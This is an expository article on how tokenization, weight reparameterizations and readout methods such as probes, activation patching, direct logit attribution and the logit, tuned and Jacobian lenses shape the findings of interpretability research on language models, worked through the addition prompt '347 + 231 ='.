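# How tokenization and readout methods affect what interpretability research finds

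## How text becomes vectors and vectors become words

Interpretability research on language models studies the numbers inside a trained model to explain how it produces its output. A language model takes text and returns a probability for every possible next piece of text. Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks that pass lists of numbers (vectors) through a stack of similar layers. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) distinguish this work from behavioural testing, which looks only at a model's inputs and outputs.

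People can read the text that goes into a model and the text that comes out, but not the vectors in between. Before the first layer, a tokenizer splits the text into tokens and a table maps each token to a vector. After the last layer, a matrix converts a vector into scores for tokens. A researcher who studies the vectors in between therefore depends on how the input was encoded and on a method for reading vectors, and either can affect the finding. The prompt "347 + 231 =" is short enough to trace from start to finish.

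### From text to tokens

A tokenizer has a fixed vocabulary, and most tokenizers work in two stages. A splitting rule first breaks the text into short pieces. Byte-pair encoding then joins neighbouring characters within each piece, following an ordered list of merges that the developers fixed before training the model. The same text always produces the same sequence of tokens, called its standard split.

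*Peek2* (Zai and Klampanos, 2026) describes the splitting rule of Llama 3, a family of open models from Meta. Digits form groups of up to three. A space attaches to the word or symbol after it, but not to a digit, so the space before 231 stands alone. According to code comments in the tokenizer library *tiktoken 3.5.1* (Docs.rs), the rule for Alibaba's Qwen 2 models is the same except that it takes one digit at a time. In the table below, ␣ marks a space.

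| Rule for digits | Tokens of "347 + 231 =" | Count | Tokens of "578" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to three (Llama 3) | 347, ␣+, ␣, 231, ␣= | 5 | 578 |
| One at a time (Qwen 2) | 3, 4, 7, ␣+, ␣, 2, 3, 1, ␣= | 9 | 5, 7, 8 |

In *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision*, Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026) use this same sum but count four and eight tokens because they leave out the spaces. They group Pythia and OLMo 2 with Llama 3, and Mistral and Gemma 2 with Qwen 2. The space before the answer in "= 578" is again a separate token, so the model has to produce it before the number unless the prompt already ends with a space, as the prompts in *The Lookahead Limitation* (2025) do.

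### From tokens to hidden states

The embedding table $W_E$ has one row for each of the $V$ tokens in the vocabulary and $d$ columns. If 347 is a single token, the model looks up its row and uses it as the vector for that position. The lookup itself doesn't indicate that 347 is a number, that it is next to 348 or that it begins with a 3. Any such information in the vectors comes from training. Splitting 347 into single-digit tokens makes the digits explicit, but then the model has to work out that the 3 stands for three hundred.

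That vector is the starting value of the residual stream, the running sum at each token position. Every layer adds to it twice, once from an attention block and once from a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network that works on each position separately. Leaving out the normalization steps inside the layer, Barez and colleagues write this as

$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell).$$

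The vector $h_\ell$ at one position is a hidden state. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) gives 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per vector as typical sizes for a model built like Llama. In such a model, our prompt has 160 hidden states if it is split into five tokens and 288 if it is split into nine.

Attention is the only part of the model that moves information between positions. Each attention head computes a query vector at the receiving position and a key vector at every position it may draw on. It takes their dot products, divides them by the square root of the head's dimension and turns the results into weights that add up to one. The head then adds a weighted mixture of vectors from those positions to the vector at the receiving position. A position can draw only on itself and earlier positions, so the last position, here "=", is the only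 one with access to the whole prompt, which is why so many experiments focus on it. Because of this restriction, the tokenizer also affects where the whole number becomes available. If 347 is a single token, the whole number is available at that position, but if it is split into digits, the model cannot yet have information at the token 3 on whether the number is 3, 34 or 347.

### From the last hidden state to a word

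After the last layer $L$ the model normalizes the hidden state. In Llama-type models this means dividing the vector by the root mean square of its entries and multiplying each entry by a learned gain; older designs such as GPT-2 also subtract the mean and add a learned offset. Call the result $n(h_L)$. The unembedding matrix $W_U$ has one row $u_w$ for each token $w$, and the dot product

$$z_w = u_w \cdot n(h_L)$$

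is the logit of that token, its raw score. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

$$p_w = \frac{e^{z_w}}{\sum_v e^{z_v}}.$$

If 578 had a logit of 12 and 588 a logit of 10, the model would give 578 about 7.4 times the probability of 588, since $e^2 \approx 7.4$.

Because the residual stream is a sum, a logit is nearly a sum too. *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (2023) splits it into one term for the original embedding and one for each attention block and each MLP, where every term is a dot product with the same unembedding vector. A researcher can therefore attribute part of the score for 578 to a particular layer, though the split is exact only if the normalization factor is held fixed.

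The model produces one token per pass. With three-digit tokens it must produce 578 in a single pass, while with single-digit tokens it produces 5, appends it to the input, and runs again for 7 and again for 8. The tokenizer therefore also determines how much of the sum the model must have worked out by the end of the first pass.

Some models have tied embeddings, meaning that the embedding table and the unembedding matrix use the same weights, so $W_U = W_E$ (or $W_U = W_E^\top$ in papers that store the unembedding with one column per token). Models with two separate matrices have untied embeddings. Tying saves a good deal of memory in small models. In *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space*, Lopardo, Harish and colleagues (2026) calculate that the two matrices hold over 73.4% of the parameters in the smallest Pythia model, which has 70 million parameters, and about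 9.2% in the 2.8-billion-parameter model. They list GPT-2, Gemma and the Qwen3 models up to 4 billion parameters as tied, and Llama 3, OLMo 2, DeepSeek-V3 and the larger Qwen3 models as untied. The difference matters when researchers read hidden states through the unembedding, because a tied model uses the same vector to represent 347 as an input and to score it as an output, while an untied model uses two vectors that need not resemble each other.

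### Probes, patching and circuits

A probe is a small classifier trained to predict some property from hidden states. It is usually linear, $\hat{y} = \mathrm{softmax}(W h_\ell + b)$, and training changes only $W$ and $b$, not the language model. To test whether the tens digit of the sum is available at "=", a researcher would run the model on many additions, save the hidden state at "=" after some layer, train the probe on the correct digits and measure its accuracy on additions it has not seen. A lens instead returns a ranked list of words. The simplest is the logit lens, which applies the model's own unembedding to the hidden state at a middle layer.

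Activation patching replaces part of a model's internal state with the state from another input. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes the procedure. Researchers run the model on a source prompt and save its states, then run it on a similar destination prompt, overwrite one chosen state with the saved one, and observe how the output changes. If the source is "347 + 241 =" and the destination is "347 + 231 =", a rise in the logit of 588 relative to that of 578 means that the patched state carries information about the difference between the two prompts.

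A circuit is a set of model components said to carry out a particular task together. Barez and colleagues define it as a subgraph of the model's computation, with components or features as nodes and the flow of information between them as edges. Heimersheim and Nanda use the term more loosely for a collection of components responsible for a behaviour, and usually don't claim that it is the smallest such collection.

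### What is decodable and what the model uses

A probe that accurately predicts the tens digit shows that the digit can be decoded from the hidden state, but not that the model uses it. In the residual stream, the vector for 347 stays in the sum at its position unless a later layer cancels it, so a probe might recover the number near the top of the model even if no layer after the tenth depends on it. The probe may also be detecting something else in the vector that merely correlates with the property. A probe with enough capacity can even compute the property itself. For example, if a hidden state holds both 347 and 231, a large nonlinear probe might learn to add them.

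A control task, which Barez and colleagues credit to Hewitt and Liang (2019), is one safeguard against an overly capable probe. The researcher trains the same kind of probe on randomly assigned labels and subtracts its accuracy from the accuracy on the real task. A large difference suggests that the probe is drawing on information in the hidden state rather than merely memorizing labels, but it does not show that the model uses that information. A probe's failure is also inconclusive, because the information may be present in a form that the probe cannot detect.

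Showing that a model uses the information in an internal state requires intervening on that state. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) sorts claims using the computer scientist Judea Pearl's causal ladder, in which evidence from one rung does not establish a claim on a higher one. Probes provide evidence of association, the lowest rung. Patching provides evidence on the next rung, intervention, and supports claims that changing a state changes the output on the prompts tested. Claims on the top rung concern what would have happened on a particular input if a state had been different, and they require further assumptions about what stays fixed.

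With "347 + 231 =" as the clean prompt and "347 + 241 =" as the corrupted one, patching can test two different things. Copying a clean state into the corrupted run (denoising) tests whether that state is sufficient to restore the answer 578. Copying a corrupted state into the clean run (noising) tests whether the clean state was necessary for that answer. Heimersheim and Nanda use a small logical example to show why the results can disagree. If component C requires input from both A and B, noising either one breaks the behaviour, but denoising only one doesn't restore it. If either input is enough for C, denoising one restores the behaviour, and noising one has no effect because the other is still intact.

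The choice of prompts also limits the result. Both prompts above add three-digit numbers, so patching between them can find the parts that deal with the changed digit but will miss any part that only registers that the task is addition. Swapping the plus for a minus would test for those parts. A subtler problem can arise when the researcher patches only one direction within a hidden state. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) explains that such a direction can combine two unrelated components, one that differs between the prompts but has no downstream effect and one that affects the output. The patch then has the expected effect, even though the direction is not the representation the model normally relies on.

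Researchers can also join the two kinds of experiment. In amnesic probing they train a linear probe, take its direction $w$ and remove that direction from the hidden state,

$$\tilde{h} = h - \frac{h \cdot w}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w,$$

and then let the model continue. A drop in performance is evidence that the model used what the probe found, provided the removal did not damage other information. No drop leaves the matter open, because the model may hold the same information elsewhere.

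### Three changes that test a finding

Suppose a researcher reports that the tens digit of the sum is present at the "=" token halfway through the model. We could check this result in three different ways, each of which varies the encoding or the readout.

The easiest test is to keep the model and input fixed and read the same hidden state with a different lens, a different type of probe, or the same probe with different labels. A finding that survives is less likely to be a product of one readout, although agreement counts for less when both methods share an assumption. For example, two lenses that both pass through the unembedding matrix can only return tokens. If the methods disagree, we need other evidence to decide which one to trust. A similar test is to rewrite the weights in a way that leaves every output the same. Joshi and colleagues report an argument by Barbiero and colleagues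 (2026) that if an explanation changes between two such equivalent descriptions of the model, the change comes from the interpreter's choice of representation and not from the model.

Researchers can instead keep the trained model and give it a different encoding of the same content. According to *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026), a newer Llama model has a token for every number of one, two or three digits. It can therefore receive 347 as one token, as 34 and 7, as 3 and 47, or as three separate digits. An addition prompt with two three-digit numbers can be split in sixteen ways, fifteen of them nonstandard, without changing how the symbols and spaces are tokenized. A model with only single-digit tokens can't be given the reverse test, because it has no token for 347. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across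 Languages* (2026) explains that because the text and model are fixed, any difference in output isolates the model's sensitivity to tokenization. A picture of the sum, passed through an image encoder, also encodes the same content but differs more from the standard tokenization.

A finding that holds when the same text is split into different tokens applies to the content and not just to one sequence of tokens, at least across the encodings tried. But the model could give 578 for all sixteen splits and still compute it in different ways, so a claim about a circuit needs patching under each encoding. Patching is awkward when the two versions have different numbers of positions. Failure is also hard to interpret, because a model trained almost entirely on standard splits may fail on an unfamiliar one without this telling us much about how it normally adds.

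Training a new model under another encoding is the change that takes the most compute. Baeumel and colleagues keep the architecture, training data and optimizer the same and vary only the number tokens. They also vary the input and output encodings separately. For 347 + 231, one version receives 3, 4, 7 and 2, 3, 1 but must answer 578 as a single token, while another receives 347 and 231 as single tokens but must answer 5, 7, 8. Comparing Llama 3 with Qwen 2 is a poor substitute because those models differ in much besides their tokenizers. Even in the controlled version, two training runs with the same tokenizer can turn out differently, so researchers need to train from several random starting points before attributing a difference to the encoding.

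A finding that recurs in the retrained models probably reflects the task, or how transformers learn it, rather than one vocabulary. If it disappears, it may still be correct for the original model but apply less broadly than its wording suggested.

A finding that passes one of these tests still needs to pass the others. A probe powerful enough to add 347 and 231 by itself could output the correct tens digit for every newly trained model, under either tokenizer, even if none of those models had computed it at that point. Only a different readout or an intervention would expose the error.

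## Changes to the weights that leave the outputs the same

We can change a model's weights in coordinated ways and still get the same probabilities for "347 + 231 =" and every other prompt. In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, Yao, Li and Liu (2026) use such changes to test quantities computed from the model's internal vectors, much as Barbiero and colleagues test explanations. If a quantity changes, it depends on which of the equivalent sets of weights the model has. Researchers often report quantities that change, including the logit of a single token and the cosine similarity between two unembedding vectors.

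### Shifting, folding and rotating

The simplest change is to add the same vector $c$ to every row of the unembedding matrix. The logit of token $w$ becomes

$$z'_w = (u_w + c)\cdot n(h_L) = z_w + c\cdot n(h_L).$$

The extra term shifts every token's logit by the same amount, so the differences between logits don't change. In the softmax, the shift becomes a common factor of the numerator and denominator and cancels, so the probabilities don't change either. The size of the shift varies from prompt to prompt because $n(h_L)$ does.

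We can also remove the gain of the final normalization. Write $\hat h$ for the last hidden state divided by its root mean square, $g$ for the gain and $\odot$ for entry-by-entry multiplication. Then

$$u_w \cdot (g \odot \hat h) = (u_w \odot g)\cdot \hat h,$$

so multiplying the gain into the unembedding and setting it to one leaves every logit exactly as it was. This is called folding. It changes the angles between the rows and their lengths, which some researchers use to find untrained tokens. A tied model also stops being tied, since its embedding table keeps the old values. In models such as GPT-2, the learned offset $b$ of the normalization becomes a constant $u_w \cdot b$ in each token's logit.

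After folding the gains in all layers of a Llama-type model, we can rotate the whole residual stream. Let $R$ be a rotation matrix, so that $R^\top R = I$. We rotate each embedding and everything the blocks write, and undo the rotation wherever a block reads:

$$e'_w = R e_w, \quad W'_{\text{write}} = R\,W_{\text{write}}, \quad W'_{\text{read}} = W_{\text{read}}R^\top, \quad u'_w = R u_w.$$

A rotation preserves length, so the normalization divides by the same number as before. Each block computes $W_{\text{read}}R^\top R\hat h = W_{\text{read}}\hat h$, so its attention weights and MLP neurons don't change either. The logits are also identical, because $(Ru_w)\cdot(R\hat h) = u_w\cdot\hat h$, even though every coordinate of every hidden state may be different. The gains have to be folded into the weights before the rotation, because scaling individual entries and then rotating gives a different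 result from rotating and then scaling.

A claim that entry 1,512 of the hidden state encodes the tens digit therefore depends on the choice of coordinates. A rotation can even remove an outlier. If a vector of 4,096 entries has a single nonzero entry of 1,000, some rotation makes every entry about 15.6. Applying the same rotation to all hidden states preserves their lengths and the angles between them.

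The weights inside an attention head can be changed more freely. The head uses queries and keys only through their dot products, so we can multiply all queries by any invertible matrix $\Lambda$ and all keys by $\Lambda^{-\top}$ without changing the result. Yao and colleagues conclude that angles between keys are not determined by the function the model computes, even in models whose position encoding restricts the choice of $\Lambda$. Their example is KeyDiff, which saves memory by discarding stored keys according to their cosine similarity. KeyDiff could discard different tokens for two sets of weights that produce identical outputs.

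Yao and colleagues accept that training produces one particular set of weights, whose geometry is a fact about that model. But they point out that researchers have to show that the geometry recurs across training runs before claiming anything more general.

### A three-token example

Suppose the vocabulary has only the tokens 578, 588 and 478, and vectors have two entries. At the "=" position, the normalized vector is (1, 1) and the gain is (2, 1), so the unembedding receives (2, 1).

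| Weights | Vector | Row for 578 | Row for 588 | Row for 478 | Logits | Cosine, 578 and 588 | Cosine, 588 and 478 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (2, 1) | (2, 0) | (0, 2) | (−1, 2) | 4, 2, 0 | 0 | 0.89 |
| Add (−3, 1) to each row | (2, 1) | (−1, 1) | (−3, 3) | (−4, 3) | −1, −3, −5 | 1 | 0.99 |
| Subtract the mean row | (2, 1) | (5/3, −4/3) | (−1/3, 2/3) | (−4/3, 2/3) | 2, 0, −2 | −0.91 | 0.80 |
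| Fold the gain | (1, 1) | (4, 0) | (0, 2) | (−2, 2) | 4, 2, 0 | 0 | 0.71 |
| Fold, then rotate by 90° | (−1, 1) | (0, 4) | (−2, 0) | (−2, −2) | 4, 2, 0 | 0 | 0.71 |

In all five versions, the logit of 578 is 2 above that of 588 and 4 above that of 478, and their probabilities are 86.7%, 11.7% and 1.6% respectively. The logit of 578 itself ranges from −1 to 4. The vectors for 578 and 588 are at right angles in the original weights, parallel after the shift and nearly opposite after centering.

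### Cosine similarity and the causal inner product

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, put the problem in a general form. Write $n$ for the vector that the unembedding receives. For any invertible matrix $A$ and any vector $\beta$, replace

$$u_w \to A u_w + \beta, \qquad n \to A^{-\top} n.$$

Each dot product $u_w\cdot n$ then changes only by a term that is the same for all tokens, so the probabilities don't change. Training depends on these vectors only through the probabilities, so it doesn't favor any choice of $A$. But $A$ can stretch some directions more than others, which changes the cosine similarity between unembedding vectors. In a real transformer, $n$ is the output of a normalization step, so only some choices of $A$ can be made by rewriting the weights. Folding the gain is one of them, and the table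 shows that it can change a cosine similarity.

*In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (2026) attributes such ambiguities to the training objective. On this view, cosine similarity is sound where training constrains the angles between vectors. The softmax objective constrains dot products between two different kinds of vector, but not the angles between vectors of the same kind.

Findings about parallel directions are safer. If the vector from "king" to "queen" is parallel to the vector from "man" to "woman", the two stay parallel after multiplication by any $A$. The survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) describes a 2024 theorem that, under certain conditions, linear properties like this one hold either in all models with the same output distribution or in none.

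To compare directions that are not parallel, Park and colleagues choose an inner product using meaning. They treat a concept as something that varies between pairs of words, such as male to female in "king" and "queen". Two concepts are causally separable if they can vary freely, like gender and the choice between English and French ("king", "queen", "roi", "reine"). A causal inner product is one under which the directions of causally separable concepts are orthogonal. The version used in their experiments is

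$$\langle a, b\rangle_C = a^\top \Sigma^{-1} b, \qquad \Sigma = \mathrm{Cov}(u_w),$$

where the covariance is over all tokens in the vocabulary, each counted once. Computing it amounts to whitening the unembedding, which means rescaling it so that its vectors vary equally in every direction. The transformation above turns $\Sigma$ into $A\Sigma A^\top$, and

$$(Aa)^\top (A\Sigma A^\top)^{-1}(Ab) = a^\top\Sigma^{-1}b,$$

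so the result is the same for every equivalent set of weights.

The formula assumes that a causal inner product exists and that there are enough mutually separable concepts to span the space. It also assumes that, for a token drawn at random from the vocabulary, its value on one concept is uncorrelated with its value on a separable one. Even under these assumptions, the theory leaves $d$ free parameters. Park and colleagues have no principle for choosing them and set them all to one for simplicity.

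Park and colleagues tested their formula for the causal inner product on 27 concepts in Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters. The tokenizer limited which words they could use. "Princess" splits into "prin" and "cess", so it has no unembedding vector of its own, and the French word "est" is also a piece of "estuary". Most separable concepts were close to orthogonal. Ordinary dot products gave similar results, which surprised the researchers, though the step from frequent to infrequent words overlapped with many unrelated concepts. In Gemma-2B, ordinary dot products failed to reflect meaning, but the causal inner product still worked. The researchers suggest that tied embeddings may be the reason.

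In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues make the main criticism, which is that whitening makes almost everything nearly orthogonal. Using code from a follow-up paper by Park's group, they found the same orthogonality for a random, untrained unembedding, for categories filled with random objects, and for joy and sadness, which they expected to point in opposite directions. In $d$ dimensions, the cosine between two random vectors has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt d$, or about 0.02 for the 2,048 dimensions of Gemma-2B. Our three-token vocabulary is an extreme case. Whitening turns any three points in a plane that are not on one line into an equilateral triangle, so the cosine between any two of the whitened, centered vectors is always −0.5, whatever the model learned.

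Near-zero values are thus weak evidence that the inner product captures meaning. Park and colleagues also found nonzero values among related concepts, such as different verb endings, which is more informative. But random word vectors would produce some of these nonzero values too. The steps from "accept" to "accepts" and from "accept" to "accepted" both subtract the vector for "accept", so if the three word vectors were orthogonal and equally long, the two steps would have a cosine of 0.5.

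They also tested steering by adding a multiple of $\Sigma^{-1}$ times the male-to-female direction to the final vector for "Long live the". As they increased the multiple, "queen" became the most likely next word, while in a set of similar prompts the balance between "king" and "King" hardly moved. Because this intervention comes after the last layer, the change in that balance is exactly the multiple times the causal inner product of the male-to-female and "king"-to-"King" directions. The test therefore confirms that the two directions are orthogonal but isn't independent evidence for it. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) provides some outside support for whitening, because a method that breaks vectors into a few learned directions found no coherent features there in an unwhitened unembedding.

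### What TransformerLens changes by default

Some of these choices come from the software used for an analysis. TransformerLens is a widely used library for reading and editing the internal states of language models. According to its reference page *transformer_lens.HookedTransformer*, its older loader makes the following changes by default.

| Default | What it does | Effect on probabilities | What else changes |
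|---|---|---|---|
| Fold normalization | Moves gains and offsets into the next matrix | None | Unembedding rows and other weights |
| Center writing weights | Subtracts the mean entry from each vector written to the residual stream | None with LayerNorm | Hidden states and their lengths |
| Center the unembedding | Subtracts the mean row | None, unless the model caps its logits | Single logits |
| Fold value biases | Moves the constant part of each head's output into the layer's bias | None | Contributions of single heads |
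| Prepend a start token | Adds a token before the text | Changes them | Every position and hidden state |

Centering the weights that write to the residual stream doesn't change GPT-2's outputs, because its normalization subtracts the mean. This reasoning doesn't apply to Llama-type normalization, which leaves the mean in. Folding the value biases into the output bias also preserves the outputs, because a head's attention weights add up to one, so a constant added to every value vector adds the same amount to the head's output wherever the head attends.

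TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/HookedTransformer.py* (2026) lists exceptions in the source code for models in which other changes to the weights would alter the outputs. The loader doesn't center the unembedding in models that pass their logits through a soft cap, a function that compresses large values. For example, if the cap is $30\tanh(z/30)$ and two tokens have logits of 12 and 10, the capped logits differ by 1.75. If centering first subtracts 11 from both, they differ by 2.00. The loader also doesn't fold the normalization in OLMo 2, because that model normalizes after its blocks instead of before them.

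Changes to the weights that preserve the outputs in exact arithmetic can still alter them slightly on a computer, because of rounding. Mixture-of-experts models send each token through only a few of many parallel MLPs, so a small rounding error can change which MLPs a token goes through. TransformerLens' *Special Cases* advises against processing the weights of these models.

Since April 2026, the recommended loader has kept the original weights, and users who need the old processing must switch it on (Larson, 2026, *TransformerLens 3.0*). The same analysis code can therefore give different individual logits under the old and new loaders, even though the model's predictions are the same.

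### How much the start token changes

The start token is a special token that many tokenizers place before a text. Adding it to a prompt changes the input, so none of the equivalences above apply. TransformerLens adds it by default, even for some models trained without it. Its developers justify this by saying that attention heads often attend to the first position when no other position is useful, and lose information from the token there. Without a start token, the first position of "347 + 231 =" holds 347 in Llama 3 but only the digit 3 in Qwen 2, so the tokenizer affects which information may be lost.

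Researchers call this concentration of attention an attention sink. It often comes with massive activations, which are a few entries of a hidden state that are far larger than the rest. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) found that Gemma-7B and two Gemma 2 models had massive activations with the start token and none without it. Three Gemma 3 models still had massive activations without the start token, but much smaller ones. All the Gemma models also predicted text less well without the start token.

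Whether a model needs a start token to form an attention sink seems to depend on how it was trained. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) compares models trained with different uses of the start token. If a model had always seen the token in first place during training, removing it eliminated the sink and greatly reduced performance. A model trained without any start token formed a slightly weaker sink at whichever token came first.

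Other experiments show that position matters as well as the token. In *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks* (2026), researchers swapped the start token with the token in position 16. A sink formed at the start token's new position, but the first position kept one too. In Llama 2 7B, the strength of the first position's sink barely changed, from 0.93 to 0.92. *What Makes Position Zero Special?* (2026) measures the effect layer by layer and finds that removing the start token affects only the shallowest layers, which an average over all layers can hide. This conflicts with the disappearance of the sink in the retrained models. Differences in training are a likely explanation, but neither experiment tests it across the same models.

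A study that averages hidden states over all positions could therefore get a very different mean with and without the start token. Adding the start token also shifts every other token one position to the right, so code that patches "position 4" may edit the wrong token.

### Direct logit attribution

Direct logit attribution splits a logit into one dot product per component. It leaves out any influence a component has through later layers.

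Shifting the unembedding by $c$ adds $c\cdot x$ to the contribution of a component whose output is $x$. This amount differs between components, so a shift can change which one appears responsible. In the three-token example, suppose (2, 1) is the sum of (2, −1) from an attention block and (0, 2) from an MLP, with normalization and gain already applied.

| Quantity | Attention block | MLP | Total |
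|---|---|---|---|
| Logit of 578, original rows | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Logit of 578, after adding (−3, 1) | −3 | 2 | −1 |
| Logit of 578, centered rows | 4.67 | −2.67 | 2 |
| Logit of 578 minus logit of 588, all three | 6 | −4 | 2 |

With the original rows, the entire contribution to 578 comes from the attention block. After the shift, the attention block appears to contribute negatively to 578 and the MLP positively. The contributions to the difference between 578 and 588 are the same in all three cases, because the shift cancels before we take any dot product.

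Centering also gives single-token attributions a definite meaning. They measure how much a component raises the logit for 578 relative to the average logit across the vocabulary. This baseline differs between models with different tokenizers because their vocabularies differ.

TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Compatibility Mode* warns that attribution code written for weights with the gain folded in gives wrong results with the original weights. If we multiply the original rows by the vector before the gain, (1, 1), the logits are 2, 2 and 1, and the model's preference for 578 over 588 disappears. Applying the gain explicitly fixes this. Fitted lenses that apply the final normalization themselves need unfolded weights for the same reason.

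### Logit difference or probability in patching

Patching changes the final vector, so the measured change in a single logit depends on the shift. Suppose a patch in our example changes the final vector from (2, 1) to (0.4, 1.4). With the original rows, the logit of 578 falls from 4 to 0.8. With the shifted rows, it rises from −1 to 1. In both cases, 578's lead over 588 goes from 2 to −2 and its probability drops from 86.7% to 7.5%.

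The shift changes neither the logit difference nor the probability, but these two measures can rank patches differently. If there are only two possible tokens and $\Delta$ is the first token's logit minus the second's, the probability of the first is $1/(1+e^{-\Delta})$. A patch that moves $\Delta$ from −6 to −4 raises this probability from 0.2% to 1.8%, while one that moves $\Delta$ from −1 to 1 raises it from 27% to 73%. Both patches change the logit difference by 2, so a component can look unimportant when measured by probability merely because the answer was still unlikely after the patch.

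The logit difference can also miss a change in the model's answer. If a patch raises the logit of 478 from 0 to 5 and leaves the correct answer, 578, at 4 and 588 at 2, the difference between 578 and 588 stays the same. But the probability of 578 falls from 87% to 26%, and 478 becomes the most likely answer. The logit difference is better for measuring how a component affects the choice between two particular answers, while probability shows whether the model would still give the right one.

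The tokenizer determines where a researcher can measure either. With three-digit tokens, the researcher can compare the logits of 578 and 588 at the first output step after the space. With single-digit tokens, both answers begin with 5, so the researcher has to append that 5 to the prompt and compare the logits of 7 and 8 at the next step.

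## Reading middle layers with the logit, tuned and Jacobian lenses

A lens ranks all the tokens in the vocabulary, so the researcher doesn't have to choose two candidate answers in advance, as they would to measure a logit difference. With "347 + 231 =", for example, we could check whether 578 is already near the top of the ranking halfway through the model. The logit lens, the tuned lens and the Jacobian lens all end with the model's own normalization and unembedding, but they differ in what they substitute for the remaining layers.

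### Three substitutes for the remaining layers

We can write all three lenses as

$$\mathrm{lens}_\ell(h_\ell)=\mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,n(M_\ell h_\ell+b_\ell)\big),$$

where the matrix $M_\ell$ and the vector $b_\ell$ replace every layer after layer $\ell$.

The logit lens makes no correction, so $M_\ell$ is the identity matrix and $b_\ell$ is zero. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist (2020), in *interpreting GPT*, introduced it for GPT-2. Since the residual stream is a sum, the final state is

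$$h_L=h_\ell+\sum_{k=\ell+1}^{L}F_k(h_{k-1}),$$

where $F_k$ is everything that layer $k$ adds. The logit lens sets the sum to zero. Its top word is the token the model would predict if it skipped the remaining layers.

Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, instead train $M_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ separately for each layer while leaving the model unchanged. Training minimizes the KL divergence between the model's final distribution $p$ and the lens's distribution $q$,

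$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_w p_w\log\frac{p_w}{q_w},$$

which is zero when the two are equal and grows as $q$ gives less probability to tokens that $p$ favors. The top word of the tuned lens is a forecast of what the model will output after all its layers have run.

The Jacobian lens comes from researchers at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, set $b_\ell$ to zero and use an average derivative as the matrix:

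$$J_\ell=\mathbb{E}_{\,\text{prompt},\,t,\,t'\ge t}\left[\frac{\partial h_{L,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right].$$

Each entry of a Jacobian measures how much one number in a final state changes when one number in the middle state changes slightly. The lens averages these Jacobians over a thousand sequences of 128 tokens, and for each position $t$ it includes the final states at that position and every later one. The top word is the one that the hidden state most disposes the model to output, now or later in the text, on average across contexts. On Claude Sonnet 4.5, the researchers stop the calculation one layer before the end because including the last layer sometimes added noise.

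| Lens | Substitute for the remaining layers | Assumption | Meaning of the top word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | Nothing | Middle and final states use the same coordinates | Prediction if the model stopped here |
| Tuned | A trained matrix and constant | A linear map plus a constant can match the final output | Forecast of the final output |
| Jacobian | The average derivative | Small changes have similar effects in different contexts | Word the model is disposed to say at some point |

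The tuned lens can rely on a correlation that the model doesn't use. Suppose two entries of a hidden state, $x$ and $y$, are always equal in ordinary text, and the later layers compute the logit for token 578 as $4y$, without using $x$. A tuned lens could predict this logit perfectly with $2x+2y$. The logit's derivative with respect to $x$ is zero, so the Jacobian lens gives $4y$. If we set $x$ to 1 and $y$ to 0, the tuned lens predicts a logit of 2, while the model produces 0.

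The Jacobian lens has a different weakness. A derivative describes small changes around a starting state, so a linear approximation of the final state also needs a constant. The lens leaves this constant out, so $J_\ell h_\ell$ does not estimate the final state. This matters when researchers score the lens on how well it predicts the next token.

The shifts and rotations of the weights described earlier don't change any of the three word lists, provided we rotate the fitted matrices too.

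### Where the logit lens failed

nostalgebraist applied the logit lens to the largest GPT-2 model, which has 48 layers, using the abstract of the GPT-3 paper as input. The earliest layers often gave nonsense, but later ones gave plausible guesses that gradually turned into the final prediction. After "an aut", one guess was "oreceptor", which later gave way to the correct "oregressive". Other predictions appeared late. In a text that used "plasma" twice in the same phrase, the second "plasma" became the top guess only in the last few layers, although the model could have copied it from earlier in the text.

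The choice of measure affected one of the conclusions. The KL divergence from the final output suggested that the model discarded the input token after a single layer. After readers objected that KL divergence is not a distance, nostalgebraist also measured the divergence from the input, and the jump after the first layer was much smaller. The input token often still ranked in the hundreds or thousands out of 50,257 tokens.

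The post also explains why the method could easily have failed. A model could rotate its vectors at each layer and still do the same computation, and applying the unembedding to the middle layers would then produce nonsense. Two features of GPT-2 make this less likely. Each layer adds to the existing vector, which tends to preserve its coordinates, and the training penalty on large weights favors many small changes over a few large ones. But neither guarantees that the coordinates stay the same.

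The logit lens seems to work poorly on several models released after GPT-2. Belrose and colleagues found that it gave no interpretable predictions before layer 21 of GPT-Neo 2.7B, an open model by EleutherAI, even in an extended version that also ran the model's last layer. It also worked poorly on the multilingual model BLOOM and Meta's OPT 125M, where its top prediction was often the input token in more than half of the layers. Tied embeddings could produce this, but they can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-2 has them too and the lens rarely ranks the input token first in its early layers.

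The logit lens can give a plausible list of tokens and still be biased towards some of them. Belrose and colleagues averaged the lens's probabilities over many texts and compared them with the model's average output. For most layers of GPT-Neo 2.7B, the KL divergence between the two averages was about 4 to 5 bits. By the same measure, the final outputs of the 160-million and 12-billion-parameter Pythia models differed by only 0.0068 bits. A word's rising probability in the logit lens may therefore reflect a bias that fades with depth rather than anything the model computed from the prompt.

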